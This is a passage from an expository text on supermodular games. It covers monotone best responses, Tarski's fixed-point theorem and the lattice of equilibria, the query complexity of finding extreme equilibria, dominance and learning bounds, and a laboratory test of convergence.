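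With these numbers, the chain fails at the supermodularity step. The best responses to t = 0 and t = 1 are (0, 1) and (1, 0), so their meet is (0, 0) and their join is (1, 1). At t = 0, the gain from adding the stall is 1 without delivery and −9 with it, but supermodularity would require 1 ≤ −9. The other three inequalities hold.

Amir and Rietzke describe two effects. The direct effect is the change in one component with the others held fixed, and it is positive here for both activities. The indirect effect comes from the components' influence on one another. Once delivery is worthwhile, it takes the van away from the stall, and losing the van outweighs the extra 0.5. If the payoff is supermodular in the player's own strategy, the indirect effect reinforces the direct one.

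In the same example, the shop has no largest best response at t = 2/3. Delivery alone and the stall alone are both best, but neither is higher than the other, and their join, doing both, earns −7.33. This happens even though the shop's payoff is continuous and it has only four options.

If the clash costs k instead of 10, and k lies between 0 and 1.5, the best choice rises from the stall alone at t = 0 to both activities at t = 1, even though supermodularity still fails. The shop gives up the stall only when k exceeds 1.5.

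The proof uses supermodularity in a single step, for a single payoff function. Amir and Rietzke take advantage of this when the aim is to compare just two situations. Let g be the payoff in the lower situation and h the payoff in the higher one. Suppose there is a supermodular function m "in between", meaning that the gain from any move to a higher strategy is at least as large under m as under g, and at least as large under h as under m. For x′ best under g and x best under h, the chain becomes

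0 ≤ g(x′) − g(x ∧ x′) ≤ m(x′) − m(x ∧ x′) ≤ m(x ∨ x′) − m(x) ≤ h(x ∨ x′) − h(x) ≤ 0.

Neither g nor h has to be supermodular. Suppose a firm chooses its output and its research spending, and its untaxed profit is supermodular in the two. One government taxes both activities, and another subsidises both. If the tax included a heavy surcharge on firms that do a lot of both, the taxed firm's profit would not be supermodular. The subsidised firm's best choices would still lie above the taxed firm's in the strong set order, because raising either activity changes untaxed profit by an amount between its effects on taxed and subsidised profit.

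### When the available strategies move too

So far the player's feasible set has been fixed, but often it depends on what the others play. Let D(y) be the feasible set when the others play y. Best responses still rise if D(y′) lies below D(y) in the strong set order whenever y ≥ y′. *Minimizing a Submodular Function on a Lattice* already covered this case, in which both the payoff and the feasible set depend on the parameter.

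The chain of inequalities hardly changes. The meet x ∧ x′ now has to be feasible against y′, since otherwise we couldn't use x′ being a best response to compare the two. Likewise, x ∨ x′ has to be feasible against y. Both conditions follow from the strong set order, because x′ is in D(y′) and x is in D(y).

Even when shop 1's profit function has increasing differences, its best response can fall if its feasible set falls as the rival's price rises. Suppose first that a regulator forbids shop 1 to charge more than 1 above its rival's price. Its feasible prices then run from 0 to the smaller of p₂ + 1 and 6. This interval rises with p₂, and so does the best response, which is now the smaller of p₂ + 1 and 3 + p₂/4. Now suppose instead that the regulator caps the sum of the two prices at 8. Against a rival charging 2, shop 1 still chooses 3.5. Against a rival charging 6, it can charge at most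 2, so its best response falls to 2.

A feasible set can grow without rising in the strong set order. Suppose a shopkeeper divides whole hours between the till and the shelves. The first hour at the till is worth 2 and further hours there add nothing, while the shelves are worth 5 if they get at least two hours and nothing otherwise. The total value is a function of till hours plus a function of shelf hours, so it is supermodular. With one hour available, the shopkeeper spends it at the till. With two, it is best to spend both on the shelves, so time at the till falls from one hour to none. The feasible set does not rise in the strong set order because (1, 0) is feasible with one hour and (0, 2) with two, but their join, (1, 2), takes three.

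### A sufficient condition

Increasing differences are sufficient but not necessary for rising best responses. In the square-root version of the network table, the gain from joining drops from 1 to about 0.73 when the other person joins too, but joining is the best response either way. In *Monotone Comparative Statics*, Milgrom and Shannon (1994) derived a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for solutions to be monotonic in this kind of problem. Vives and Vravosinos point out that many results about supermodular games need only that each player's largest and smallest best responses exist and rise.

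However, when best responses rise without increasing differences, adding a fee to one strategy can make them fall. With a joining fee of 0.8 in the square-root version of the network table, joining brings a gain of 0.2 if the other person stays out and a loss of about 0.07 if the other person joins, so the best response falls. No fee could do this with the original payoffs, where the gains before the fee are 1 and 2.

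Sarver proves a general version for a player who chooses a number. Suppose we want best responses to rise whatever constant cost or subsidy we attach to each unit of the player's strategy, and whichever strategies are available. Increasing differences are then necessary as well as sufficient. If they fail, there are two strategies for which the gain from choosing the higher one shrinks when the other players move up. We can set the unit cost so that the cost of moving from the lower strategy to the higher one is between the smaller gain and the larger one. A player with only these two options then chooses the higher strategy when the others' strategies are lower, and the lower strategy when the others' strategies are higher.

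## Why does a supermodular game have a largest and a smallest equilibrium?

For any strategy profile s in a supermodular game, let H(s) be the profile in which every player plays its largest best response to the others' strategies in s. Because each player's largest best response rises with the others' strategies, H(s) rises with s. If H(s) = s, every player is playing a best response, so s is an equilibrium. The smallest best responses define another function, L(s), with the same properties. We can therefore find equilibria by looking for fixed points of H and L, the profiles that these functions map to themselves.

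### Tarski's theorem

A function F from an ordered set to itself is monotone if x ≤ y implies F(x) ≤ F(y). Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that every monotone function from a complete lattice to itself has a fixed point, and that its fixed points form a complete lattice, so there is a largest and a smallest one. The function does not have to be continuous.

On the interval from 0 to 1, the graph of F starts on or above the diagonal, because F(0) ≥ 0, and ends on or below it, because F(1) ≤ 1. Since F never falls, its graph can jump only upwards, and an upward jump cannot take it from above the diagonal to below it. So the graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

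In a general complete lattice, let u be the least upper bound of all points x with x ≤ F(x). The lowest point of the lattice is one such point.

1. If x ≤ F(x), then x ≤ u, so F(x) ≤ F(u) and hence x ≤ F(u). This makes F(u) an upper bound of all these points. Since u is the least upper bound, u ≤ F(u).
2. Applying F to both sides gives F(u) ≤ F(F(u)). So F(u) is itself one of the points x with x ≤ F(x), and therefore F(u) ≤ u.

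Together the two steps give F(u) = u. Every fixed point satisfies x ≤ F(x) and is therefore at most u, so u is the largest fixed point. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that the greatest lower bound of all points with F(x) ≤ x is the smallest fixed point.

By the theorem, H has a largest fixed point u, which is an equilibrium. Any equilibrium e satisfies e ≤ H(e), because each player's strategy in e is a best response and H(e) consists of the largest best responses. Since u is an upper bound of all points with this property, e ≤ u, so u is the largest equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the smallest fixed point of L is the smallest equilibrium. The existence of these two equilibria is Topkis's 1979 theorem.

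Comparing e with H(e) is necessary because an equilibrium need not be a fixed point of H. For example, if no player's payoff depends on its own strategy, every profile is an equilibrium, but H maps every profile to the highest one and L maps every profile to the lowest. The highest and lowest profiles are then the only fixed points of H and L, respectively.

### The equilibria in between

Vives studied the structure of the whole set of equilibria in 1990, and in 1994 Lin Zhou proved a more general result, that the equilibria of a supermodular game form a complete lattice. This means that any collection of equilibria has a least equilibrium above all of them and a greatest equilibrium below all of them. Zhou extended Tarski's theorem to functions that assign each point a set of points instead of a single one. In a game, the function assigns each strategy profile the set of all best responses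 to it.

Take a collection of equilibria and let w be their join among all profiles. Let s be any profile at or above w. Since s is at least as high as each equilibrium in the collection, each player's largest best response to s is at least as high as their strategy in each of those equilibria. So each player has a best response to s that is at or above their strategy in w. Let M(s) be the profile in which each player uses the smallest such best response.

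The function M is monotone. Suppose s ≤ t, and let b and c be one player's strategies in M(s) and M(t). By Topkis's monotonicity theorem, the meet of b and c is a best response to s. The meet is also at or above the player's strategy in w, and b is the smallest such best response, so b is at or below the meet and b ≤ c. Tarski's theorem, applied to the profiles at or above w, then gives M a smallest fixed point z, which is an equilibrium. If e is any other equilibrium at or above w, then M(e) ≤ e, so z ≤ e. The same argument with the order reversed gives the greatest equilibrium below the whole collection.

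The argument assumes that there is a smallest best response above a given strategy. When a player has infinitely many best responses, this requires the set of best responses to contain the joins and meets of all its subsets, not only of pairs. Zhou used topology to derive that property, but Yu found in *Existence and Structure of Nash Equilibria for Supermodular Games* (2024) that two of the statements used in the derivation are false.

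Zhou's proof used two claims about the interval topology of a lattice, in which the basic closed sets are the points at or above a given point and the points at or below a given point. The first is that a sublattice of a complete lattice contains the joins and meets of all its subsets exactly when it is closed. The second is that compact sets are closed. Yu's counterexample to both claims starts from infinitely many elements, no two of which can be ranked, and adds one element below all of them and one above. The only closed sets in this lattice are the finite ones and the whole lattice. Removing one of the unranked elements therefore leaves a set that is compact and contains the joins and meets of all its subsets, but is not closed.

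Zhou's theorem is still true. Yu replaced the false statements with a theorem that Topkis had stated without a published proof, that a sublattice contains the joins and meets of all its subsets exactly when it is compact in the interval topology. Yu proved this theorem and used it to complete Zhou's argument. Yu's version also covers games in which one player's choice restricts what another may choose, provided the allowed profiles form a sublattice. For games without such restrictions, it also holds with infinitely many players. A companion paper, Yu's *Nash equilibria of quasisupermodular games* (2024), gives a version for a wider class of games and uses no topology.

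### Why the join of two equilibria may not be an equilibrium

The equilibria form a lattice under the ordinary order, but not necessarily a sublattice of the set of profiles. If we take each player's higher strategy from two equilibria, or each player's lower one, the resulting profile may not be an equilibrium. *On the equilibrium lattice of supermodular games* (Neary, 2026) shows how this happens in a six-player example.

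Suppose that six people each decide whether to join a network, and each joins exactly when more than 60 per cent of their contacts join. Person 2 has three contacts: persons 3, 4 and 6. Person 4 is also in contact with person 5, and person 6 with person 1. There are no other contacts. So person 2 joins exactly when at least two of their three contacts do, persons 4 and 6 each join exactly when both of their contacts do, and persons 1, 3 and 5 each do the same as their one contact.

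| Equilibrium | Who joins |
|---|---|
| Smallest | Nobody |
| A | 2, 3, 4 and 5 |
| B | 1, 2, 3 and 6 |
| Largest | Everybody |

Neither A nor B is higher than the other. In their meet among all profiles, only persons 2 and 3 join. This is not an equilibrium, because only one of person 2's three contacts joins, so person 2 leaves, and then person 3 does. The greatest equilibrium below both A and B is the one in which nobody joins.

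Neary proves that this procedure always works when each player has two strategies and a unique best response. Players start from the meet of two equilibria and revise downwards until nobody wants to. Nobody wants to move up at the meet, because a player who stays out there also stays out in one of the two equilibria, where the others' strategies are at least as high. Downward moves make joining less attractive, so the process ends at an equilibrium. The process cannot pass below any equilibrium that lies under both of the original ones, because the players who join in that equilibrium still want to join when the others' strategies are higher. For the join, players revise upwards instead.

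If two players each choose a single number and always have a unique best response, any two equilibria can be ranked. Player 2's best response never falls when player 1's strategy rises, so the equilibrium with the higher strategy for player 1 has at least as high a strategy for player 2.

### Iterating from the top and the bottom

Tarski's proof shows that the largest and smallest equilibria exist but gives no practical way to find them. A simple way to find the largest is to start at the highest profile and apply H repeatedly. The first step cannot go up, and because H is monotone, neither can any later step. Every equilibrium e stays at or below the sequence, because e ≤ s implies e ≤ H(e) ≤ H(s). So if the sequence ends at an equilibrium, that equilibrium is the largest. Similarly, applying L repeatedly from the lowest profile leads up to the smallest equilibrium.

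In the example of the two shops, each shop's best response to a price p is 3 + p/4. If both start at 6 and repeatedly best respond, their prices are 4.5, 4.125, 4.03 and so on, falling towards 4. If they start at 0, their prices are 3, 3.75, 3.94 and so on, rising towards 4. The largest and smallest equilibria are therefore the same, so both shops charging 4 is the only pure equilibrium.

The two sequences can also have different limits. Etessami, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria*, use a simplified version of the economist Peter Diamond's search model, in which businesses put effort into finding partners. Suppose there are two searchers, each choosing an effort between 0 and 2. A searcher who chooses x while the other chooses y receives

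xy − x³/3.

The mixed derivative is 1, so the payoff has increasing differences. The marginal gain from effort is y − x², so the best response is √y. If both players start at 2 and repeatedly best-respond, their efforts fall to 1.41, 1.19, 1.09, 1.04 and so on towards 1. If both start at 0, they stay there, because √0 = 0. The largest equilibrium is therefore (1, 1), with a payoff of 2/3 each, and the smallest is (0, 0), with a payoff of 0 each.

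The only equilibria are at 0 and 1, because an equilibrium requires x = √y and y = √x, so x must equal its own fourth root. The equilibrium at 0 is unstable. If both searchers start at 0.01 and repeatedly best respond, their efforts become 0.1, 0.32, 0.56, 0.75 and so on, rising towards 1. The iteration from the bottom reaches the equilibrium at 0 only because it starts exactly there.

From a profile in the middle, some players' best responses may be to raise their strategies and others' to lower them, and the order of moves can decide the outcome. In the six-person network, suppose that persons 2, 3 and 5 have joined. If person 4 moves next, that person joins because both of their contacts have, and the group reaches equilibrium A. If person 2 moves next, that person leaves because only one of their three contacts has joined, and the others then leave too.

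Neary shows how to find the lowest and highest equilibria that players can reach from a given profile by revising one at a time. They reach the lowest if they make all the downward revisions first and then all the upward ones, and the highest if they reverse the order. From the profile in which players 2, 3 and 5 have joined, the lowest is the equilibrium in which nobody joins and the highest is equilibrium A.

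### Why the iteration needs continuity

If every strategy set is finite, the iteration must stop, because each step lowers at least one player's strategy until nothing changes. With infinitely many strategies, the iteration may approach a limit without reaching it, and the limit need not be an equilibrium.

Suppose that each of two players chooses a number between 0 and 2 and receives −(x − r(y))², where x is its own number and y is the other's. Let r(y) = (1 + y)/2 if y is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. The best response to y is r(y), and since r never falls, the payoff has increasing differences. If both players start at 2 and repeatedly choose their best responses, they choose 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1. But the best response to 1 is 0, so (1, 1) is not an equilibrium. Tarski's theorem still applies, and the only equilibrium is (0, 0). Restarting the iteration from (1,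 1) reaches it here, but other functions may require many restarts. Etessami and colleagues describe the iteration as converging to the extreme fixed point on a box of real numbers, but this requires a continuity condition.

The game violates the requirement that payoffs be order continuous in the others' strategies. As y falls towards 1, the payoff from choosing 1 approaches 0, but at y = 1 it drops to −1.

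The continuity conditions in the definition of a supermodular game rule this out. Consider the iteration from the top, in which strategies fall. For one player with payoff f, let yⁿ be the others' strategies in round n and bⁿ the player's largest best response to them. These sequences fall to limits y* and b*. In each round, f(bⁿ, yⁿ) ≥ f(s, yⁿ) for any alternative strategy s, because bⁿ is a best response. We want to show that f(b*, y*) ≥ f(s, y*).

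Since bⁿ is at least b* and yⁿ is at most y¹, increasing differences give

f(bⁿ, yⁿ) − f(b*, yⁿ) ≤ f(bⁿ, y¹) − f(b*, y¹).

On the right side, only the player's own strategy changes from round to round. Upper semi-continuity means that payoffs cannot drop at the limit, so the right side cannot stay above a positive number as n grows. Any advantage of bⁿ over b* therefore vanishes, and b* does at least as well against yⁿ as s does, apart from an amount that tends to zero. Since b* and s are fixed, only the others' strategies change in this comparison. By order continuity in those strategies, b* also does at least as well as s against y*, so b* is a best response to y*.

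The same reasoning shows that the limit of a rising sequence of equilibria is also an equilibrium. Monotonicity alone does not guarantee this. For example, suppose F(x) = x for x from 0 up to but not including 1, and F(x) = 2 for x from 1 to 2. The fixed points are all the numbers from 0 up to but not including 1, together with 2. Milgrom and Roberts use this set as an example of a complete lattice with a gap. Within the set, the least upper bound of the numbers below 1 is 2, but in the whole interval from 0 to 2 it is 1.

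### Symmetric games

A game is symmetric if all players have the same strategy set and exchanging players changes nothing but their names. If we exchange two players' strategies in an equilibrium of such a game, we get another equilibrium. In the largest equilibrium, each player's strategy is at least as high as in any other equilibrium, so each of the two players' strategies must be at least as high as the other's, and they are equal. This holds for any two players, so all players use the same strategy. The same is true of the smallest equilibrium.

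The largest and smallest equilibria of a symmetric supermodular game are symmetric, and every other equilibrium lies between them. So if the game has only one symmetric equilibrium, it has no other pure equilibrium. For the shops, solving p = 3 + p/4 therefore finds every pure equilibrium. For the searchers, the solutions of x = √x give both the largest and the smallest equilibrium.

Equilibria between the extremes can still be asymmetric. Suppose two business partners each choose an effort in buying and an effort in selling, both between 0 and 1. One partner's buying is useful only with the other's selling. A partner who chooses (a, b) while the other chooses (c, d) receives 2ad + 2bc − a² − b², so the best response is a = d and b = c. In the smallest equilibrium both partners do nothing, and in the largest both put full effort into both tasks. Another equilibrium has one partner do all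 the buying and the other all the selling.

If strategies are single numbers and best responses are unique, a symmetric supermodular game has no asymmetric equilibrium. If one player chose a higher number than another, the first would face opponents' strategies no higher than those the second faces. The first player's best response would then be no higher than the second's, which is a contradiction.

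### The cost of finding an equilibrium

Suppose each strategy is a list of whole numbers from 1 to N, with d components in total across all players. Etessami and colleagues count how many times a method has to evaluate the best-response function, and call each evaluation a query. Iterating from the top or bottom takes at most (N − 1)d steps, since each step changes at least one component by at least 1. For two components with a million values each, that could be almost two million steps.

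In the worst case, no method for finding an extreme equilibrium can do much better. Etessami and colleagues first show how to turn any monotone function F into a supermodular game. Player 1 chooses x and receives −(x − y)², while player 2 chooses y and receives −(F(x) − y)², with each payoff summed over the components if there are several. Player 1's best response is x = y and player 2's is y = F(x), so the equilibria are the profiles (x, x) with F(x) = x.

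A logical formula with n yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ possible assignments, which can be numbered from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. Let F(x) = x if assignment x makes the formula true and F(x) = x + 1 otherwise, with F(2ⁿ) = 2ⁿ. This function is monotone, and its smallest fixed point is below 2ⁿ exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. Finding the smallest equilibrium is therefore NP-hard, even with two players who each choose a single number. A method that can only query F may have to try every number.

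In the same game, (2ⁿ, 2ⁿ) is plainly an equilibrium. Finding some equilibrium can be much easier than finding the largest or smallest. Suppose two players each choose a number. We pick a strategy x for player 1, let player 2 respond to x, and let player 1 respond to that. If player 1's response is x again, we have found an equilibrium. If it is higher than x, there is an equilibrium above x, and if it is lower, there is one below. Each round therefore halves the range left to search, so with a million strategies this takes about 20 rounds.

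Nested searches of this kind also work for functions with more components. With two components, we fix the second at its middle value and search for a value of the first that the function leaves unchanged. The function's output in the second component then shows which half of that component's range to keep. Each outer step requires an inner search, so the number of queries grows as (log N)². With d components, it grows as (log N)^d. If there are two players and each one's strategy has d components, the problem has size d rather than 2d, because we can combine their responses into one function as before.

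Etessami and colleagues proved that no method, even a randomised one, can achieve a better growth rate than (log N)² with two components. In their hard cases, a rising path leads from the lowest point to the fixed point, and a falling path leads there from the highest point. Off these paths, the function's value shows only which side of them a point lies on. So a method has to search along the paths for the fixed point, and at each stage of that search it has to search for the paths themselves.

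They expected the exponent to rise with the number of components, so three components would require (log N)³ queries. In 2022 John Fearnley, Dömötör Pálvölgyi and Rahul Savani found a method for three that needs only (log N)². In March 2026 *The Mystery Deepens*, by Chen, Li and Yannakakis, achieved the same for four. Researchers began to consider whether (log N)² is enough for any fixed number of components.

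*Dimension Amplification for Tarski Fixed-Point Query Lower Bounds* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) proves that no single exponent is enough for every number of components, and that nine components require (log N)³ queries. *The Six-Dimensional Tarski Problem is Ω(log³ n)-Hard* (Zólomy, 2026) proves the same bound for six components. Both papers' results are for methods that do not randomise. *Tarski Fixed Points in Quasi-FPT Queries* (Chen, Li and colleagues, October 2026) gives a method whose exponent grows only with the logarithm of d, and proves that the exponent must grow at about that rate even for methods that randomise. Together, these results give the following exponents of log N for methods that do not randomise.

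| Components d | Proved necessary | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 to 10 | 3 | 3 |
| More than 10 | 2 + log₃(d/2), rounded down | 1 + log₂((d + 2)/3), rounded up |

The number of queries also includes a factor that depends on d, and in the new method this factor is 5^d. No method can keep the number of queries polynomial in both d and log N, so a game with many strategy components can need too many queries to solve, even though each component is easy to handle on its own.

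When we count queries, we assume that we can only evaluate the best-response function, and we ignore the computation between queries. In practice, we usually have formulas for the payoffs, which a method might exploit. Etessami and colleagues showed that finding some equilibrium is then no harder than finding the kind of fixed point that Brouwer's theorem guarantees for continuous functions. Nash used that theorem to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may randomise. Etessami and colleagues also showed that a fast method for finding an equilibrium would settle other open problems, such as how quickly we can solve Condon's simple stochastic games, in which two players and chance move a token around a network.

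In November 2026, Batziou, Hollender and colleagues, in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, gave strong evidence that no fast method exists for finding a fixed point of a monotone function. They convert another problem, called Unique End of Potential Line, into this one. In that problem, a program gives the next and previous points on a line, along with a number that rises at every step. The line may be exponentially long, and the task is to find its end. If no method is much faster than walking along the line, then the time needed to find a fixed point grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the function's description. The same conclusion follows from several standard cryptographic assumptions.

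A similar assumption, that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time, turned out to be false in October 2026. Batziou and colleagues explain why this does not refute their own assumption. We can translate the line problem into 3-SAT, but the time saved then depends on the length of the whole description, which can be much longer than the number of digits needed to record a position on the line. The time needed to walk the line depends on that number of digits. They still chose a weaker assumption than the direct counterpart of the one that failed, and it is enough for their result.

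## What do the extreme equilibria say about all other play?

The largest and smallest pure equilibria also limit what players do when they randomise, follow a mediator, reason about one another or learn from experience. These limits come from strict dominance. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do.

In the two-shop game, shop 1 earns 2 + p₂ more by charging 3 than by charging 2. This gain is positive at every price its rival could choose, so 3 strictly dominates 2. Similarly, 4.5 strictly dominates 6. The same reasoning removes every price below 3, the best response to the rival's lowest price, and every price above 4.5, the best response to its highest. If each shop expects the other to stay between 3 and 4.5, every price below 3.75 or above 4.125 becomes strictly dominated, because these are the best responses to 3 and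 4.5. Each round shrinks the range to a quarter of its previous width, and only the equilibrium price of 4 survives every round.

### The deletion step

Milgrom and Roberts proved that this works in every supermodular game. Suppose the others' strategies lie between a lowest profile a and a highest profile b, and let h be a player's largest best response to b. If a strategy z is not at or below h, then the meet z ∧ h strictly dominates it. For every profile y between a and b,

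f(z, y) − f(z ∧ h, y) ≤ f(z, b) − f(z ∧ h, b) ≤ f(z ∨ h, b) − f(h, b) < 0.

The first inequality follows from increasing differences, because z is at least as high as z ∧ h. The second follows from supermodularity in the player's own strategy. The third holds because z ∨ h is strictly higher than h, and no strategy above the largest best response is a best response.

When a strategy is a single price, z ∧ h is h. With two components, z can be above h in one and below it in the other. If h is (3, 5) and z is (4, 2), then (3, 2) dominates z, because it cuts the first component to 3 and leaves the second alone. By the same argument with the order reversed, if l is the smallest best response to a, and z is not at or above l, then z ∨ l strictly dominates z.

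After each round of deletion, the bounds on the surviving strategies are the profiles reached by iterating best responses from the top and the bottom, so they converge to the largest and smallest equilibria. Deletion never removes an equilibrium strategy, because each one is a best response to other strategies that also survive. Each player's largest and smallest surviving strategies are therefore the ones played in these two equilibria.

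Some strategies between these bounds may still be dominated. Suppose the two business partners can choose only efforts of 0, 1/2 or 1, and an effort of 1/2 carries a fee of 10. Zero effort then strictly dominates 1/2, although 1/2 lies between the two extreme equilibria.

### Randomising, mediators and reasoning

No strategy removed by repeatedly deleting strictly dominated strategies is allowed under three other theories of play. In a mixed equilibrium, players may randomise, and each player's random choice is a best response to the others'. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a profile at random and privately recommends to each player their part of it, and nobody gains by disobeying. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief that gives weight only to the others' rationalizable strategies. The pure equilibria are allowed under all three theories, so all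 three have the same upper and lower bounds, the largest and smallest pure equilibria.

If the partners can choose only efforts of 0 and 1, a partner who works gains 1.5 when the other works and loses 0.5 when the other does not. In one mixed equilibrium, each works with probability 1/4. In one correlated equilibrium, a mediator tosses a coin and tells both to work or both to rest. Average effort lies between 0 and 1 in both equilibria.

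The mixed equilibrium is fragile, because a partner who thinks the other will work with probability slightly above 1/4 strictly prefers to work. Vives and Vravosinos cite a general result by Echenique and Edlin that if increasing differences are strict, equilibria in which at least two players randomise are unstable under a broad class of learning rules.

If a supermodular game has only one pure equilibrium, the upper and lower bounds coincide. The game then has no other equilibrium, mixed or correlated, and each player has only one rationalizable strategy. In a symmetric game, the same conclusions hold if there is only one symmetric equilibrium.

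Milgrom and Roberts use this to solve an arms race with infinitely many periods. Each country's benefit B depends on the difference between the two stocks of weapons, and the cost of investment rises ever more steeply. In a symmetric equilibrium the difference is always zero, so the marginal benefit of a weapon is B′(0) in every period. If a fraction δ of weapons wears out each period and countries discount the next period by a factor ρ, an extra weapon is worth B′(0)/(1 − ρ(1 − δ)) over its lifetime. Each country invests until the marginal cost equals this value, which determines a unique level of investment that is the same in every period.

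For smooth games in which each strategy is a number, they also use a test based on derivatives. For each player, they add the second derivative of the payoff with respect to the player's own strategy to its mixed derivatives with the other players' strategies. If this sum is negative everywhere for every player, there is only one equilibrium. For each shop the sum is −4 + 1 = −3.

Suppose the smallest and largest equilibria differ, and take the player whose strategy differs most between them. From the smallest to the largest, no other player's strategy rises by more than this player's, so the negative sum means that this player's marginal payoff falls. But the marginal payoff is at most zero at the smallest equilibrium, because the player does not want to move up, and at least zero at the largest, because the player does not want to move down. It therefore cannot have fallen, so the two equilibria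 must be the same.

### When the bounds say little

Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that for some games the bounds are "so wide that our result is of little help". In the partnership, zero effort and full effort are both equilibria, so the bounds include every strategy the partners have and the theorem rules none of them out.

Deleting weakly dominated strategies can rule out equilibria that survive strict dominance. Suppose two people each gain 1 if both join a network, and otherwise get nothing. Both joining and both staying out are equilibria, so strict dominance removes neither strategy. But joining is never worse than staying out and is sometimes better, so staying out is weakly dominated. Deleting it leaves only the better equilibrium. Vives and Vravosinos note that Sobel has derived bounds for this kind of deletion in a slightly broader class of games. Weak dominance does not rule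 out zero effort for the partners, since zero effort is strictly best against zero effort.

### Learning from past play

The bounds also apply to players who never reason about dominance and only respond to past play. Milgrom and Roberts count a strategy as justified if no single alternative would have done better against every profile in the range of the others' recent play. For example, if two rival shops have charged (2, 5) and (3, 4), the range a third shop considers includes every pair with a first price from 2 to 3 and a second price from 4 to 5. A learning process is adaptive if, for any starting date, from some later date on every player's choices are justified by play since the starting date or lie between justified choices.

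The result covers players who respond to the last round, players who respond to the average of all past rounds (fictitious play), and Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability. It excludes players who keep experimenting with strategies they have no reason to expect to do well. For those players, Milgrom and Roberts apply the result only to the dates when nobody experiments.

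The proof repeats the deletion step over time. All play starts between the lowest and highest profiles, so after some date it lies between the best responses to those profiles. Repeating the argument from that date narrows the range again. Play therefore enters or approaches the range between the extreme equilibria. If there is only one equilibrium, play converges to it.

With several equilibria, adaptive play may never settle. For example, if one partner starts with full effort and the other with none, and each responds to the other's last choice, they swap efforts every round forever.

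If players revise one at a time, the lowest and highest equilibria they can reach from the current profile give tighter bounds. For games in which each player has two strategies and a unique best response, Neary proved that the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises as players revise. In the six-person network, when persons 2, 3 and 5 have joined, one move by person 2 or person 4 makes the bounds equal.

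Random shocks can also prevent endless swapping. Benaïm and Faure (2018), in *Stochastic Approximation, Cooperative Dynamics and Supermodular Games*, proved that fictitious play with random shocks to payoffs converges in supermodular games, as Hofbauer and Sandholm had conjectured. Over time, play follows a solution of a differential equation, while the shocks push it away from unstable equilibria. Faure has also studied a rule for players who know only their own payoffs and adjust a numerical strategy according to how their last change to it affected those payoffs. This rule converges to a stable equilibrium in all games with strategic complements.

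### How a change in conditions moves the equilibria

Suppose payoffs depend on a parameter t, such as a cost or a tax, and every player's payoff has increasing differences in their own strategy and t. Milgrom and Roberts proved that raising t cannot lower the largest or the smallest equilibrium. Raising t never lowers H(s), the profile of largest best responses to s, so every profile that satisfied s ≤ H(s) still does. The largest equilibrium is the least upper bound of these profiles, so it cannot fall. A similar argument works for the smallest.

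If shop 1 has to pay c for each unit it sells, its best response becomes 3 + c/2 + p₂/4. When c rises from 0 to 1.5, shop 1's equilibrium price rises from 4 to 4.8 and shop 2's from 4 to 4.2. Shop 2 raises its price, although its own costs have not changed, because shop 1 now charges more.

Equilibria between the extremes can fall when best responses rise. Suppose each partner also pays 0.2 per unit of effort, so that the best response to y is 2y − 0.2, kept between 0 and 1. The equilibria are 0, 0.2 and 1. If the charge falls to 0.1, the best response rises to 2y − 0.1, within the same limits, but the middle equilibrium falls to 0.1.

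But if partners start at 0.2 when the charge falls, their best responses rise to 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and then 1, rather than falling to 0.1. Vives and Vravosinos give the general result that, after t rises, best responses starting from any old equilibrium lead to an equilibrium at least as high. Citing Echenique, they add that equilibria which fall continuously as t rises are unstable.

### Which equilibrium the players prefer

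If each player's payoff rises with the others' strategies (positive spillovers), the largest equilibrium is the best equilibrium for everyone and the smallest is the worst. Let y and z be equilibria with y at least as high as z. In y, a player gets at least as much as they would by switching to their strategy in z while the others stay at y. Switching would give them at least as much as they get in z, because the others' strategies are at least as high in y. We only have to check for positive spillovers at each player's lowest strategy, because increasing differences imply that if the others' higher strategies help the player there, they also help at every higher strategy.

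The best equilibrium is not always the best outcome, since both shops would earn more at a price of 6 than in their only equilibrium. Players can also disagree about which equilibrium is best. Milgrom and Roberts give the example of a new technology that becomes more attractive as others adopt it. People who were badly served by the old technology prefer the equilibrium with the most adoption, and people who were well served by it prefer the one with the least.

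### A laboratory test

Chen and Gazzale (2004), in *When Does Learning in Games Generate Convergence to Nash Equilibria?*, tested whether people converge to equilibrium more reliably when a game is supermodular. In their game, player 1 produces x units of a good, which harms player 2. The players first announce prices from 0 to 40. Player 1 then chooses x, pays a tax of p₂ per unit, and player 2 receives p₁ per unit. The payoffs, apart from a fixed sum for player 1, are

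24x − x²/80 − p₂x − α(p₁ − p₂)² for player 1, and p₁x − x²/40 − β(p₁ − p₂)² for player 2.

The last terms are penalties for announcing different prices. Player 1's best price always equals p₂. Unless output reaches its cap, player 1 produces 40(24 − p₂) units, which makes player 2's best price (960 + (β − 20)p₁)/(β + 40). In equilibrium both players announce 16, whatever the penalties. But player 2's best response rises with p₁ only if β is above 20, and the announcement game is supermodular only if β is at least 20. The researchers could therefore change the degree of complementarity without moving the equilibrium.

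They ran 27 sessions with 324 students at the University of Michigan. Each session had 60 rounds, and the computer randomly rematched the players every round. The table gives the share of prices within 1 of the equilibrium in the last 20 rounds of the four treatments with α = 20.

| β | Slope of player 2's best response | Player 1 near equilibrium | Player 2 near equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 30% | 30% |
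| 18 | −0.03 | 46% | 61% |
| 20 | 0 | 48% | 58% |
| 40 | 0.25 | 44% | 65% |

With α = 10, the shares were 20% for both players when β was 0, and 37% and 60% when β was 20. Raising β from 0 to 18 or 20 significantly increased the share of prices exactly at equilibrium, but raising it from 18 to 20, or from 20 to 40, made no significant difference. So a game just short of supermodular did about as well as a supermodular one, with no jump at the threshold. No treatment had β between 0 and 18, so we do not know where in that range the improvement starts.

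Convergence was far from complete. At β = 20, player 2's best price is 16 whatever player 1 announces, but player 2 chose exactly 16 only 28% of the time in the last 20 rounds. Missing by one unit cost player 2 only about 1.4 cents.

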